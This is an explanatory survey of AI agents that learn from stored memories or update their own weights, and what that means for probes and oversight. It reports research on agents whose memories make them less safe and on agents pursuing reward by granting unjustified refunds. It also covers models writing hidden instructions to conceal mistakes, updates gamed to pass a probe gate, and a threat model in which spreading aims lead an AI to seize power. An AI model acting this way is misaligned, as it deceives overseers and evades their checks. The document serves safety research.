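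### What the files show and what only activations show

Some events can be explained only with records kept outside the model. In August 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an incident in which many agents had coordinated through shared messages. Investigators needed those messages to explain what had happened. Outside records are also needed to explain a search that ran in Python, or a false rule that entered an agent's notes weeks ago. If the harness keeps old versions of the notes, a reader can find out when the rule first appeared and what the agent had just seen. The model's current activations contain nothing about that history unless it is also in the context.

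Studying reasoning that the model never wrote down requires its activations. In the health questions, comparing the answers with and without the researchers' change showed that the change affected them, but the chain of thought gave a different explanation. Finding out how the change influenced the answers would require looking inside the model. Similarly, editing a note and rerunning the step can show whether the note matters, but not how the model interpreted it. Activations may reveal whether the model treated the note as a guess or as an established fact, though this method is subject to all the problems with probes in long contexts.

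Suppose Astra walks into a patrol in tu93. The cause might be a mistake in `patrol_solver.py`, which anyone could find by running the program on the logged moves. Or the program might be correct but have received an outdated position, which anyone could check with a record of its inputs. If the program and its input were both correct, Astra must have misread the result or ignored it, and the files can't show which. OpenAI could look for an answer in the chain of thought, which is hidden from outsiders. If Astra wrote nothing there, only its activations are left, and outsiders can't record those either. Researchers who started with the activations would have little idea what to look for, because they wouldn't know that the program had given Astra the right move.

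## What changes when a deployed system also updates its weights?

If an agent's notes contain a false rule about patrols, someone can delete the line. But if the agent has also trained on those notes, the rule may remain in its weights. The training may also have changed the weights in other ways, so a probe fitted to the old weights may give wrong results on the new ones.

### Where the learning goes

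A system can keep what it learns in text files, as in most of the examples so far, or in several places closer to the model.

Cached activations are the nearest to text. As a transformer reads, it keeps each token's keys and values so that later tokens can attend to them. Software can save this cache and load it again, which spares the model from rereading the text. Some designs have a memory module, a small network whose weights change during use while the rest of the model stays fixed. Adapters are extra weights that training adds to the originals. A common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

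```
W' = W + B A
```

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, then W contains 16.8 million numbers and the adapter contains 262,144, or 1.6% as many. An adapter is a real patch that applies to every token, unlike the implicit patches described earlier, which leave the weights unchanged. Lastly, a developer can retrain the main weights.

| Where the learning goes | How to undo it | What an earlier finding can still claim |
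|---|---|---|
| Text files | Edit or delete the file | Accounts of mechanisms hold, but a direction's meaning may shift with the new text |
| Cached activations | Discard the cache | The same, though nobody can read the cache as text |
| Memory module | Reset the module | Accounts of the fixed parts and the update rule hold, but not accounts of the module's contents |
| Adapter | Remove the adapter | Everything holds with the adapter off, but researchers have to test again with it on |
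| Main weights | Restore a saved copy | The finding describes the old version and is only a hypothesis about the new one |

The table doesn't rank the places by how much they affect a model. A long conversation about chakras reversed a truth direction without changing any weights, and a small adapter might not affect that direction at all.

### A memory that trains while it reads

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a transformer a memory module, M, that learns during use. For each token, fixed matrices produce a key k and a value v, much as in attention. M then trains to output the value when it receives the key:

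```
loss = |M(k) - v|^2
S    = η * (previous S) - θ * gradient of the loss
M    = (1 - α) * (previous M) + S
```

The gradient is large when M predicts the value badly, so Behrouz and colleagues call it "surprise". The number η sets how much earlier surprise carries over, which helps the memory keep what comes just after an unexpected event. Old contents fade at a rate set by α, and θ is the step size. The model computes all three from each token, using rules it learned in training.

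Suppose M is a single number that starts at 0, with θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and the model reads the pair k = 1, v = 2 twice:

```
first time:    gradient = 2*(0 - 2)   = -4      S = 0.4                M = 0.4
second time:   gradient = 2*(0.4 - 2) = -3.2    S = 0.2 + 0.32 = 0.52  M = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88
```

To recall something, the model passes a query through M without updating M. A query of 1 now returns 0.88. If the model kept reading the same pair, the answer would settle at 1.6 rather than 2, because the fading keeps pulling M back towards 0. This is much like the attention layer that learned y = w·x from its context, but that layer never calculated w, whereas here the number is stored in M and a researcher can look it up. A real memory, though, is a network with many weights, which are as hard to interpret as any others.

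The largest model tested had 760 million weights. The version that feeds its memories back into the context found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens of text 97.4% of the time, compared with 4.4% for an earlier design that also trains as it reads. Without the fading, the memory module's accuracy on a long-context test fell from 92.7% to 85.6%.

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) got less encouraging results in *Titans Revisited*, an independent reproduction for which they had to build their own version because the original code wasn't available. The memory did help, for example raising a ranking score on film recommendations from 0.34 to 0.43. But when they froze the rest of the trained network and let only the memory keep learning from news articles, accuracy barely moved over 50 passes and then slowly got worse. They suspect that the fixed matrices that produce the keys and values become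 a poor fit for the memory as it changes. Their model was small and read text in short chunks, so this doesn't refute the original results, but it casts doubt on whether a memory module can keep learning on its own.

The learning may also be temporary. *ATLAS* (2025), which develops a similar memory, notes that skills typically don't carry over once the memory is cleared, and so uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "training". A module that the operator clears after every document is closer to a cache than to a retrained model, even though its weights change. An earlier finding would need rechecking within a document but would apply again at the start of the next one.

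### Training part of the main network

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) trains some of the network's ordinary layers instead of using a separate memory. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient step to reduce its errors in predicting them, the same objective as in its original training. It also takes these steps on text it has written.

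Training a normal model this way helps little, because its starting weights aren't suited to further updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulate the updates during the original training and adjust the starting weights so that the model predicts well after updating. To limit forgetting, they update only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks, and give each of those blocks a second MLP that never changes. In their model, 88 million of the 760 million weights can change, or about 12%.

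With 3 billion weights, this model predicted texts of 128,000 tokens slightly better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. However, it found a passkey hidden in a text of that length only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. The updates stored what was useful for prediction but almost no exact details, and the model apparently found the passkey only when it was still in the attention window, which covers about 6% of the text.

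Reading 128,000 tokens changes the weights 128 times, but never in the first three quarters of the blocks. Those blocks produce the same activations for the same input, so a probe on them would give the same score after all 128 updates. The later blocks might respond to those activations differently, however. If a direction in an early block used to lead to a refusal, the probe could still detect that direction correctly after the model had stopped refusing.

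### A model that writes its own training data

In the systems above, people chose what the model trains on and how. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) lets the model make part of that choice. Its system, SEAL, gives Qwen2.5-7B a passage and asks it to list the passage's implications. SEAL then trains an adapter on the list and asks the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text.

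The model also learns to write better lists. For each of 50 passages, it writes five lists, and the researchers train and test an updated copy on each one, three times over. They keep the list that led to the best answers and train the model to write more like it. One round takes 750 separate updates and about six hours on two high-end chips. After two rounds, the results were:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
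|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before learning to write them | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped the model answer questions. After the model had practiced writing its own lists, training on them worked slightly better than training on lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

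Zweiger and colleagues also had a smaller model choose the learning rate and ways of varying the examples for its own training on visual puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, up from 20% before it had practised choosing. But the researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had picked because they knew the right settings would solve them.

In a test of forgetting, SEAL learned eight passages in a row and was retested on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on those passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. Nothing in SEAL's training rewarded it for remembering. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each proposed update against preset measures and rejects or scales down any that would damage earlier learning.

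An overseer can read SEAL's lists before the model trains on them, which makes them easier to audit than the gradient steps of a memory module. But SEAL rewards lists that teach the model well, whether or not a person finds them informative, and an overseer can't tell from reading a list what the model will learn from it.

### The same facts in the context and in the weights

A model that trains on its notes may not behave as it did when it could read them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required some inference. Most of the facts used nonsense words, so the model couldn't know them already.

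The largest difference between giving the model text in context and fine-tuning it on that text came from a test about invented celebrities. For example, the training text might say that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and the test would ask who directed the film. With all the training text in its context, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, because it chose names it had been trained to predict, regardless of the question.

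The gap between context and fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. Context had only a modest advantage when the model had to infer from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp, and a larger one for syllogisms. In a richer set of facts about 110 invented categories, the model got some reversals right with fine-tuning alone, perhaps because related facts supported the same answer. Both methods did badly when the model knew only which larger group a category belonged to.

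Lampinen and colleagues then had the model read the data in context, write out what followed from it, and train on those inferences as well. This closed most of the gap and sometimes worked better than having the data in context. It probably helps explain SEAL's results, since SEAL also trains on implications.

The study mainly used one model, and its nonsense words may have made some tasks artificially hard. Its results also don't show that context always generalises better. In the puzzle experiments by Lenton and colleagues, training the smaller model's weights helped on new puzzles while notes did little. Still, the study shows that moving knowledge into the weights can change which questions a model answers correctly. A safety test of an agent that can read its notes is therefore weak evidence about the same agent after it has trained on them.

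### Retrieval or fine-tuning in ChatGPT

Users usually can't see whether a product's memory relies on retrieving stored text or updating the model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT better access to a user's earlier conversations. In the comments on Herd's essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), the writer gwern wondered whether OpenAI was only retrieving old text or also doing some light fine-tuning for each user.

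Another commenter, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, thought per-user fine-tuning almost certainly wasn't happening. OpenAI saves money by sending each request to any free machine, and a model tuned to one user would tie that user to particular machines. This cost argument is weaker for small adapters, which are easier to copy between machines.

gwern later agreed, for a different reason. Users reported that ChatGPT either knew something from an earlier session or didn't, and was never in between. Retrieval would produce this pattern, because software either finds the relevant passage and puts it in the context or fails to find it. Fine-tuning should leave vaguer memories and let details from many recent sessions leak into the answers. gwern concluded that ChatGPT was using ordinary retrieval plus a written summary of the user.

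The inference is reasonable but indirect. The celebrity experiment suggests that fine-tuned knowledge can also look all-or-nothing, because the model could recall a fact in one direction but failed completely in the other. It also suggests a sharper test, in which a user mentions an invented fact in one session and asks about it in reverse in another. If the system can answer only in the original direction, fine-tuning becomes a more likely explanation, although a search that fails on the reversed wording would produce the same result.

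The exchange concerns one product in 2025, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT or its competitors work in late 2026. A developer could settle this for its own product by disclosing whether any weights change between sessions, and how often. Without that information, outside researchers can't tell whether their findings about a released model need rechecking.

### How long probes last

Developers face a milder version of this problem whenever they fine-tune a model, and some researchers have tested whether tools built for one version work on the next. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can keep working after a model is trained on a reasoning model's outputs, even though the relevant directions have rotated. It also reviews earlier work. Shrivastava and Holtzman found in 2025 that probes trained on base models often worked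 on the instruction-tuned versions. In a comparison covering Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, sparse autoencoders from the base models reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse. The autoencoders' features remained relevant but activated in different patterns, so the old labels could be misleading even where the reconstruction was good.

When an update turns a direction, a probe's test results can also be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that harmful requests score 4, harmless ones score 0, and the monitor raises an alarm above 3. If an update turns the direction by 60 degrees, the harmful requests score 4 × cos 60° = 2. The monitor would miss all of them, but they still score higher than the harmless ones, so a test that only checks the ranking would give the probe a perfect score. The common 0.5-to-1 probe score measures only ranking, so a study can report good transfer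 for a probe whose alarm no longer works.

Probes can keep working after very large changes to the weights. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses probes during a model's original training to predict how well it will do on benchmarks. On Apertus-8B, a probe trained at step 400,000 still scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000. On OLMo3-7B, one type of probe stayed at about 0.75 until the end of training, but another fell from 0.67 to 0.56, which is close to chance. How long a probe keeps working therefore depends on its design as well as on how much the model changes.

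The outlook for a probe is worse when the model is trained against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tunes models to lower a probe's score for harmfulness or dishonesty. It warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the bad behaviour continues. The study therefore also tests probes that keep training on the original labelled examples after each change to the model, and probes that restart from scratch.

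All of these results come from training by developers. A system like SEAL would make many small updates itself, and drift too slight to notice after one update could build up over hundreds.

### Rechecking after an update

The simplest safeguard is to compare the old probe with a newly fitted one on labelled examples after every update, as in the test proposed earlier for two harnesses. Researchers should also confirm that the old probe was good before the update. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) first tested a probe for what models believe on held-out data, where it scored 0.947 with Qwen3-14B and 0.966 with Llama-3.3-70B. The study then froze the probe and applied it to fine-tuned versions to measure its drift.

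Comparing two versions of a model is easier in one way than comparing two harnesses, because researchers can give both versions identical text. Any difference in the activations must then come from the update.

With an adapter, they can also analyse just the part that changed. If a probe with direction v reads the output of the adapted matrix, the adapter changes its score on an input x by v·(BAx). Here is a small case:

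```
B = column (1, 0)     A = row (0, 2)     BAx = (2*x2, 0)

probe v = (0, 1):   score changes by 0       for every x
probe v = (1, 0):   score changes by 2*x2
```

This adapter doesn't affect the first probe on any input, and anyone can prove this without running the model. But the proof covers only one matrix. If earlier layers also have adapters, x itself will have changed, and researchers have to measure it again.

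These checks are practical for a system that updates once per document, but much less practical for one that updates every 1,000 tokens or keeps a separate adapter for each of a million users. An operator could check a sample of the versions and save copies along with the text each was trained on. If a problem appeared later, investigators could test the saved versions to find the update that caused it.

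A gate like the one in *STABLE* could catch problems earlier by rejecting any update that worsens a safety probe's readings. But SEAL trains its model to write lists that lead to successful updates. If success included passing the gate, the model might learn to write lists that keep the probe's readings good without removing the problem. The operator would need at least one other probe that isn't used to decide which updates to accept, and would have to refit it as the model changed.

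## Can stored memories change what a system pursues?

An agent doesn't have to train on its notes for them to change how it behaves. Herd, in the essay whose comments debated ChatGPT's memory, argues that stored beliefs alone could change what an agent in effect pursues, even if its developers had given the underlying model the aims they intended. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agents that remember what they learn on the job are more useful than agents that don't, so developers will build them.
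2. Such an agent will store beliefs about the world as well as skills and routine facts, such as which folder a report goes in.
3. Some new beliefs change which actions a fixed set of values recommends.
4. The agent's behaviour can therefore drift away from what its developers tested.

To support the first premise, Herd compares language models to people with a rare form of amnesia, who know a great deal but can't form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions but would never learn which errors recur. When Herd wrote the essay in April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory. The game-playing agents described earlier write and revise their own notes, so this premise has held up well.

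For the third premise, Herd gives the example of a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child may have cared about animals all along and not known this fact. Herd accepts that most learning is less dramatic and only helps an agent pursue the aims it already has. His argument doesn't establish how often beliefs with the more dramatic effect arise. His evidence on this was thin. It consisted of reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and of models that made radical statements in long conversations with each other, and he had not checked any of these reports closely.

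### One belief and a different choice

Suppose a customer-service agent has to decide whether to give a refund to someone who isn't entitled to one. It values a satisfied customer at 10 points, and an unjustified refund costs 4. It picks the action with the higher value:

```
value of action  =  10 * P(satisfied | action, memory)  -  cost of action

before:   decline = 10*0.50 = 5.0     refund = 10*0.60 - 4 = 2.0     so decline
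after:    decline = 10*0.50 = 5.0     refund = 10*0.95 - 4 = 5.5     so refund
```

Between the two decisions, the agent stored a note that customers who get refunds are nearly always satisfied. The weights haven't changed, and neither have the values, the 10 and the 4. If someone deletes the note, the agent goes back to declining.

The numbers are invented, and a language model probably doesn't do this sum, but something similar happened in an experiment. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that stored its past cases and consulted them. They tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to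 earn high ratings. Ten queries in one scenario can't show how common this is, but the case suggests that a single stored event can be enough to change what an agent pursues.

### Changed beliefs and changed values

A perfect probe for the refund agent's values would correctly give the same reading before and after the note, even though the agent would behave differently. An overseer would have to find the new belief, either by reading the note or by using a probe that someone had thought to build for that particular belief.

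A note in memory can also contain a new aim, such as keeping a certain server running no matter what. Studying the weights would never reveal this aim. A probe on the activations might, but only once the note is in the context, and it would have to distinguish an aim the model has adopted from one that merely appears in its context.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that memories leave a detectable trace in a model's activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, stored notes that only described a user's personal habits moved the activations along the same directions as explicit instructions to behave in a certain way, such as to cut costs. A probe trained on instructed behaviour might therefore detect the influence of a memory that nobody wrote as an instruction. But this result comes from one model and concerns traits such as impatience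 and thrift, which are far from lasting goals. The directions might also change in a long context, as the factuality direction did.

In another of Herd's examples, an agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and it stores that conclusion, which falls somewhere between a belief and a value. The agent still aims to be helpful and harmless to people, but that aim now covers different beings. Whether its values have changed is partly a matter of definition. A probe for concern about people might give the same result as before, but a researcher could find the difference by testing whether the model now represents another AI agent as a person.

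*MicroVerse* (2026) studies 25 simulated agents that can rewrite profiles of their own values, moral boundaries and goals. The paper warns that a rewritten profile doesn't by itself show that the model has acquired a lasting value or acts any differently.

### How a rare aim could spread

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, also from 2025 and by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes Herd's concern further. It examines how an aim that a model has only occasionally could become common. "Misaligned" here means contrary to what the developers want. In the paper's example, an AI sometimes objects to how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally writes a note that makes it care more about the issue in later sessions. Eventually the aim might become strong enough to motivate the AI to take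 power from the developer.

Redwood Research takes this possibility seriously mainly because of a selection effect. A model that pursues lasting influence in one session has a reason to leave messages for later sessions, a reason it lacks in other sessions. The accumulated messages could therefore overrepresent the most worrying aims.

A small calculation shows why testing before release might miss this. Suppose that one session in 1,000 leaves such a note, and that sessions are independent until a note exists:

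```
chance of at least one note in 100 test sessions:         1 - 0.999^100   =  10%
chance of at least one note in 1,000 deployed sessions:   1 - 0.999^1000  =  63%
```

Behaviour that began in 0.1% of sessions will appear in every later session if each one reads the note and acts on it. Testing more sessions would help, but Redwood Research points out that developers can't easily recreate the long history of notes that a deployed system builds up, in which each note influences the next.

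It also gives reasons for doubt. It calls the risk speculative, reports no clear examples, and leaves open whether such aims would spread through text, stored activations, shared workspaces or further training. Developers would probably notice and prevent the accidental forms. The model starts out mostly well behaved, so it could help check its own memory, and an operator can always reset it. Redwood Research mostly suggests countermeasures of this kind: repeated checks during deployment, readable memory, occasional resets, and a monitor that doesn't share the agent's memories.

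Related cases have since come to light. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, cite reports from OpenAI of models that wrote unauthorised instructions into their own compaction summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) argues that agents passed on goals as well as information in the shared-message incident that METR investigated. These cases make it harder to dismiss the idea that aims can pass from one session to another. None of them is an example of a rare value slowly growing stronger over a deployment, and that part of the account remains speculative.

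### Remembering events

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks*, describes four risks of letting an agent keep records of events in which it took part. The records could help the agent keep a deception consistent over time, and they could retain things that users wanted kept private. They could make the agent more aware of its own situation, for example by letting it learn when safety audits usually happen. They could also make its behaviour harder to predict. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. Later, when asked to bake, it walks into the neighbour's flat and takes some, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked permission.

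People could also use the same records to make agents safer, by monitoring what an agent did, explaining why, and checking that nobody was misusing it. DeChant also points out that an agent's own history is unusually easy to withhold from it, whereas an agent with internet access can look up almost anything else.

He proposes that people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and that agents should not be able to edit them. Barring agents from editing their memories conflicts with systems like the growing "playbook", where the improvement comes from the model's own lessons. But it may limit improvement less than it seems to, because Fox and colleagues' agent hardly needed its own notes when it had the harness's log.

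Even an accurate record that the agent couldn't edit would not have prevented the refund problem. The agent really had given a refund and received a high rating, but it drew the wrong conclusion from this.

### What researchers have measured

Herd, Redwood Research and DeChant rely almost entirely on argument. Experiments have since tested several steps in that argument: whether a long history pulls agents away from an assigned goal, whether stored experience makes them less safe, and whether an aim can pass from one session to another. None of the experiments described here followed an ordinary agent through months of real work to see whether it acquired a lasting new aim, and none tested whether a probe could detect one.

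Work on assigned goals began with *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). Its agents managed a simulated investment fund and had to either maximise profits or minimise carbon emissions. They received news and emails containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without this pressure. When the prompt simply stated the goal, four models scored from 0.51 to 0.93 with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift in every case, and with it Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

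Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, with that model's history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

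In another of their tests, each model pursued profits for 15 rounds before the researchers changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal. Evidently, a record of past behaviour can outweigh a current instruction in some models.

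Some of this drift came from poor execution rather than a changed goal. Models often identified the right goal but failed to sell shares left over from the old one, and a clearer prompt fixed this for GPT-5-mini. The score doesn't show whether an agent had the wrong goal or pursued the right one badly.

Shao and colleagues tested a memory that persists across tasks. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of ordinary programming problems three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. The effect is large for experience unrelated to harmful requests, but the comparison was with an empty memory, so it isn't clear whether the strategies themselves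 mattered or whether any long technical text would have done the same.

Dabas and colleagues did include that control. They gave eight models either neutral notes about a user or notes of the same length and style that revealed a trait, such as impatience. In one case, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose how thoroughly to check a product catalogue before a large merge. Given the notes about traits, the models changed between 38% and 83% of the critical settings to a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% given neutral notes. These are worst cases, because they had refined the 105 scenarios to make the effect as large as possible. Part of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" in both a note and a menu of settings. When the notes and the task shared no such words, the effect was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4.

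*DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports a similar influence on written reasoning. On questions without a checkable answer, stored details about the user shifted the reasoning by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model.

The experiment by Das and colleagues comes closest to Redwood Research's account. Each of their 20 scenarios has two sessions. In the first, a prompt gives the agent a misaligned goal that it cannot yet act on. The second has an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task, but the agent inherits the memory from the first session and has the means to carry out the goal. The researchers counted a run as a success only if the first agent stored the goal and the second acted on it. Across ten models, this happened in 58% of runs when the prompt stated the goal, and in 18% when it described only what the agent cared about. It never happened in control runs without the misaligned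 prompt.

The researchers searched for prompts that would produce this behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it would arise on its own. The experiment supports Redwood Research's account that later sessions will often act on an aim they find in memory, but it doesn't test the account's claim that the aim first appears without anyone putting it there.

### The model still interprets the memory

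One objection to Herd is that a memory can only act through the model, which influences both what the agent stores and whether it follows the memories it retrieves. Das and colleagues' measurements partly support this objection. With the goal stated in the prompt, their success rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also ran ten longer tests, with up to 100 unrelated sessions between the one that stored the goal and the one that could act on it. The three most harmful goals became less effective, and in two of those cases an agent in an intervening session had flagged the stored goal as malicious or suspicious. However, in five of the eight tests where the memory grew substantially, the goal was about as effective at the end as at the start.

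Herd thinks aligning the core model remains useful. When a commenter predicted that most current alignment work would stop working with future systems, he replied that a learning agent is still built around a language model. He expects training methods, interpretability and behavioural tests to stay relevant, but thinks they probably leave a gap.

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's stored experience favored a shortcut that was bad for the user or the business. In one, a medical agent whose past reassurances had earned good feedback advised someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Without the stored experience, no model took it, so every model would have passed a test run with an empty memory.

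Telling the models to treat memories as references and make their own decisions reduced the average rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%. The same instruction raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% originally. The model's judgement therefore matters, but asking the model to use it restored only part of its earlier behaviour.

### Reading and erasing memories

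If stored memories are legible, people can inspect them and erase the bad ones. This works best for notes that openly state a harmful aim. The refund agent's lesson would be harder to catch because it looks like ordinary business advice. In Das and colleagues' experiment, screening notes before the agent stored them roughly halved the spread of misaligned goals but did not stop it.

Erasing one item may not remove its influence either. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small test with GPT-4.1 mini. The researcher changed the agent's description of itself from cautious to decisive, let it build up memories, and then restored the cautious description but kept the memories. The agent remained more decisive than it had been originally, because the memories formed under the decisive description still shaped what it did.

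It can also be hard to know which sentences to delete. Geng and colleagues tested which parts of a long text changed models' political answers. For each question, they masked the sentences most related to it, up to 200 at a time. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers without masking and between 83% and 90% with it. The influence seems to have come from the text as a whole. However, their software judged relevance by similarity of meaning and may have missed important sentences. The texts were also in the context rather than in a lasting store. Still, if an overseer searched an agent's memory for passages on a topic and deleted them, the agent's behavior might change little.

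Wiping the entire memory is more reliable. This restores the system that was tested, as long as the weights and harness are the same and no copies of the memories remain in files or shared workspaces. But the agent also loses everything useful it had learned, and if customers keep giving high ratings for refunds, it may well learn the same lesson again.
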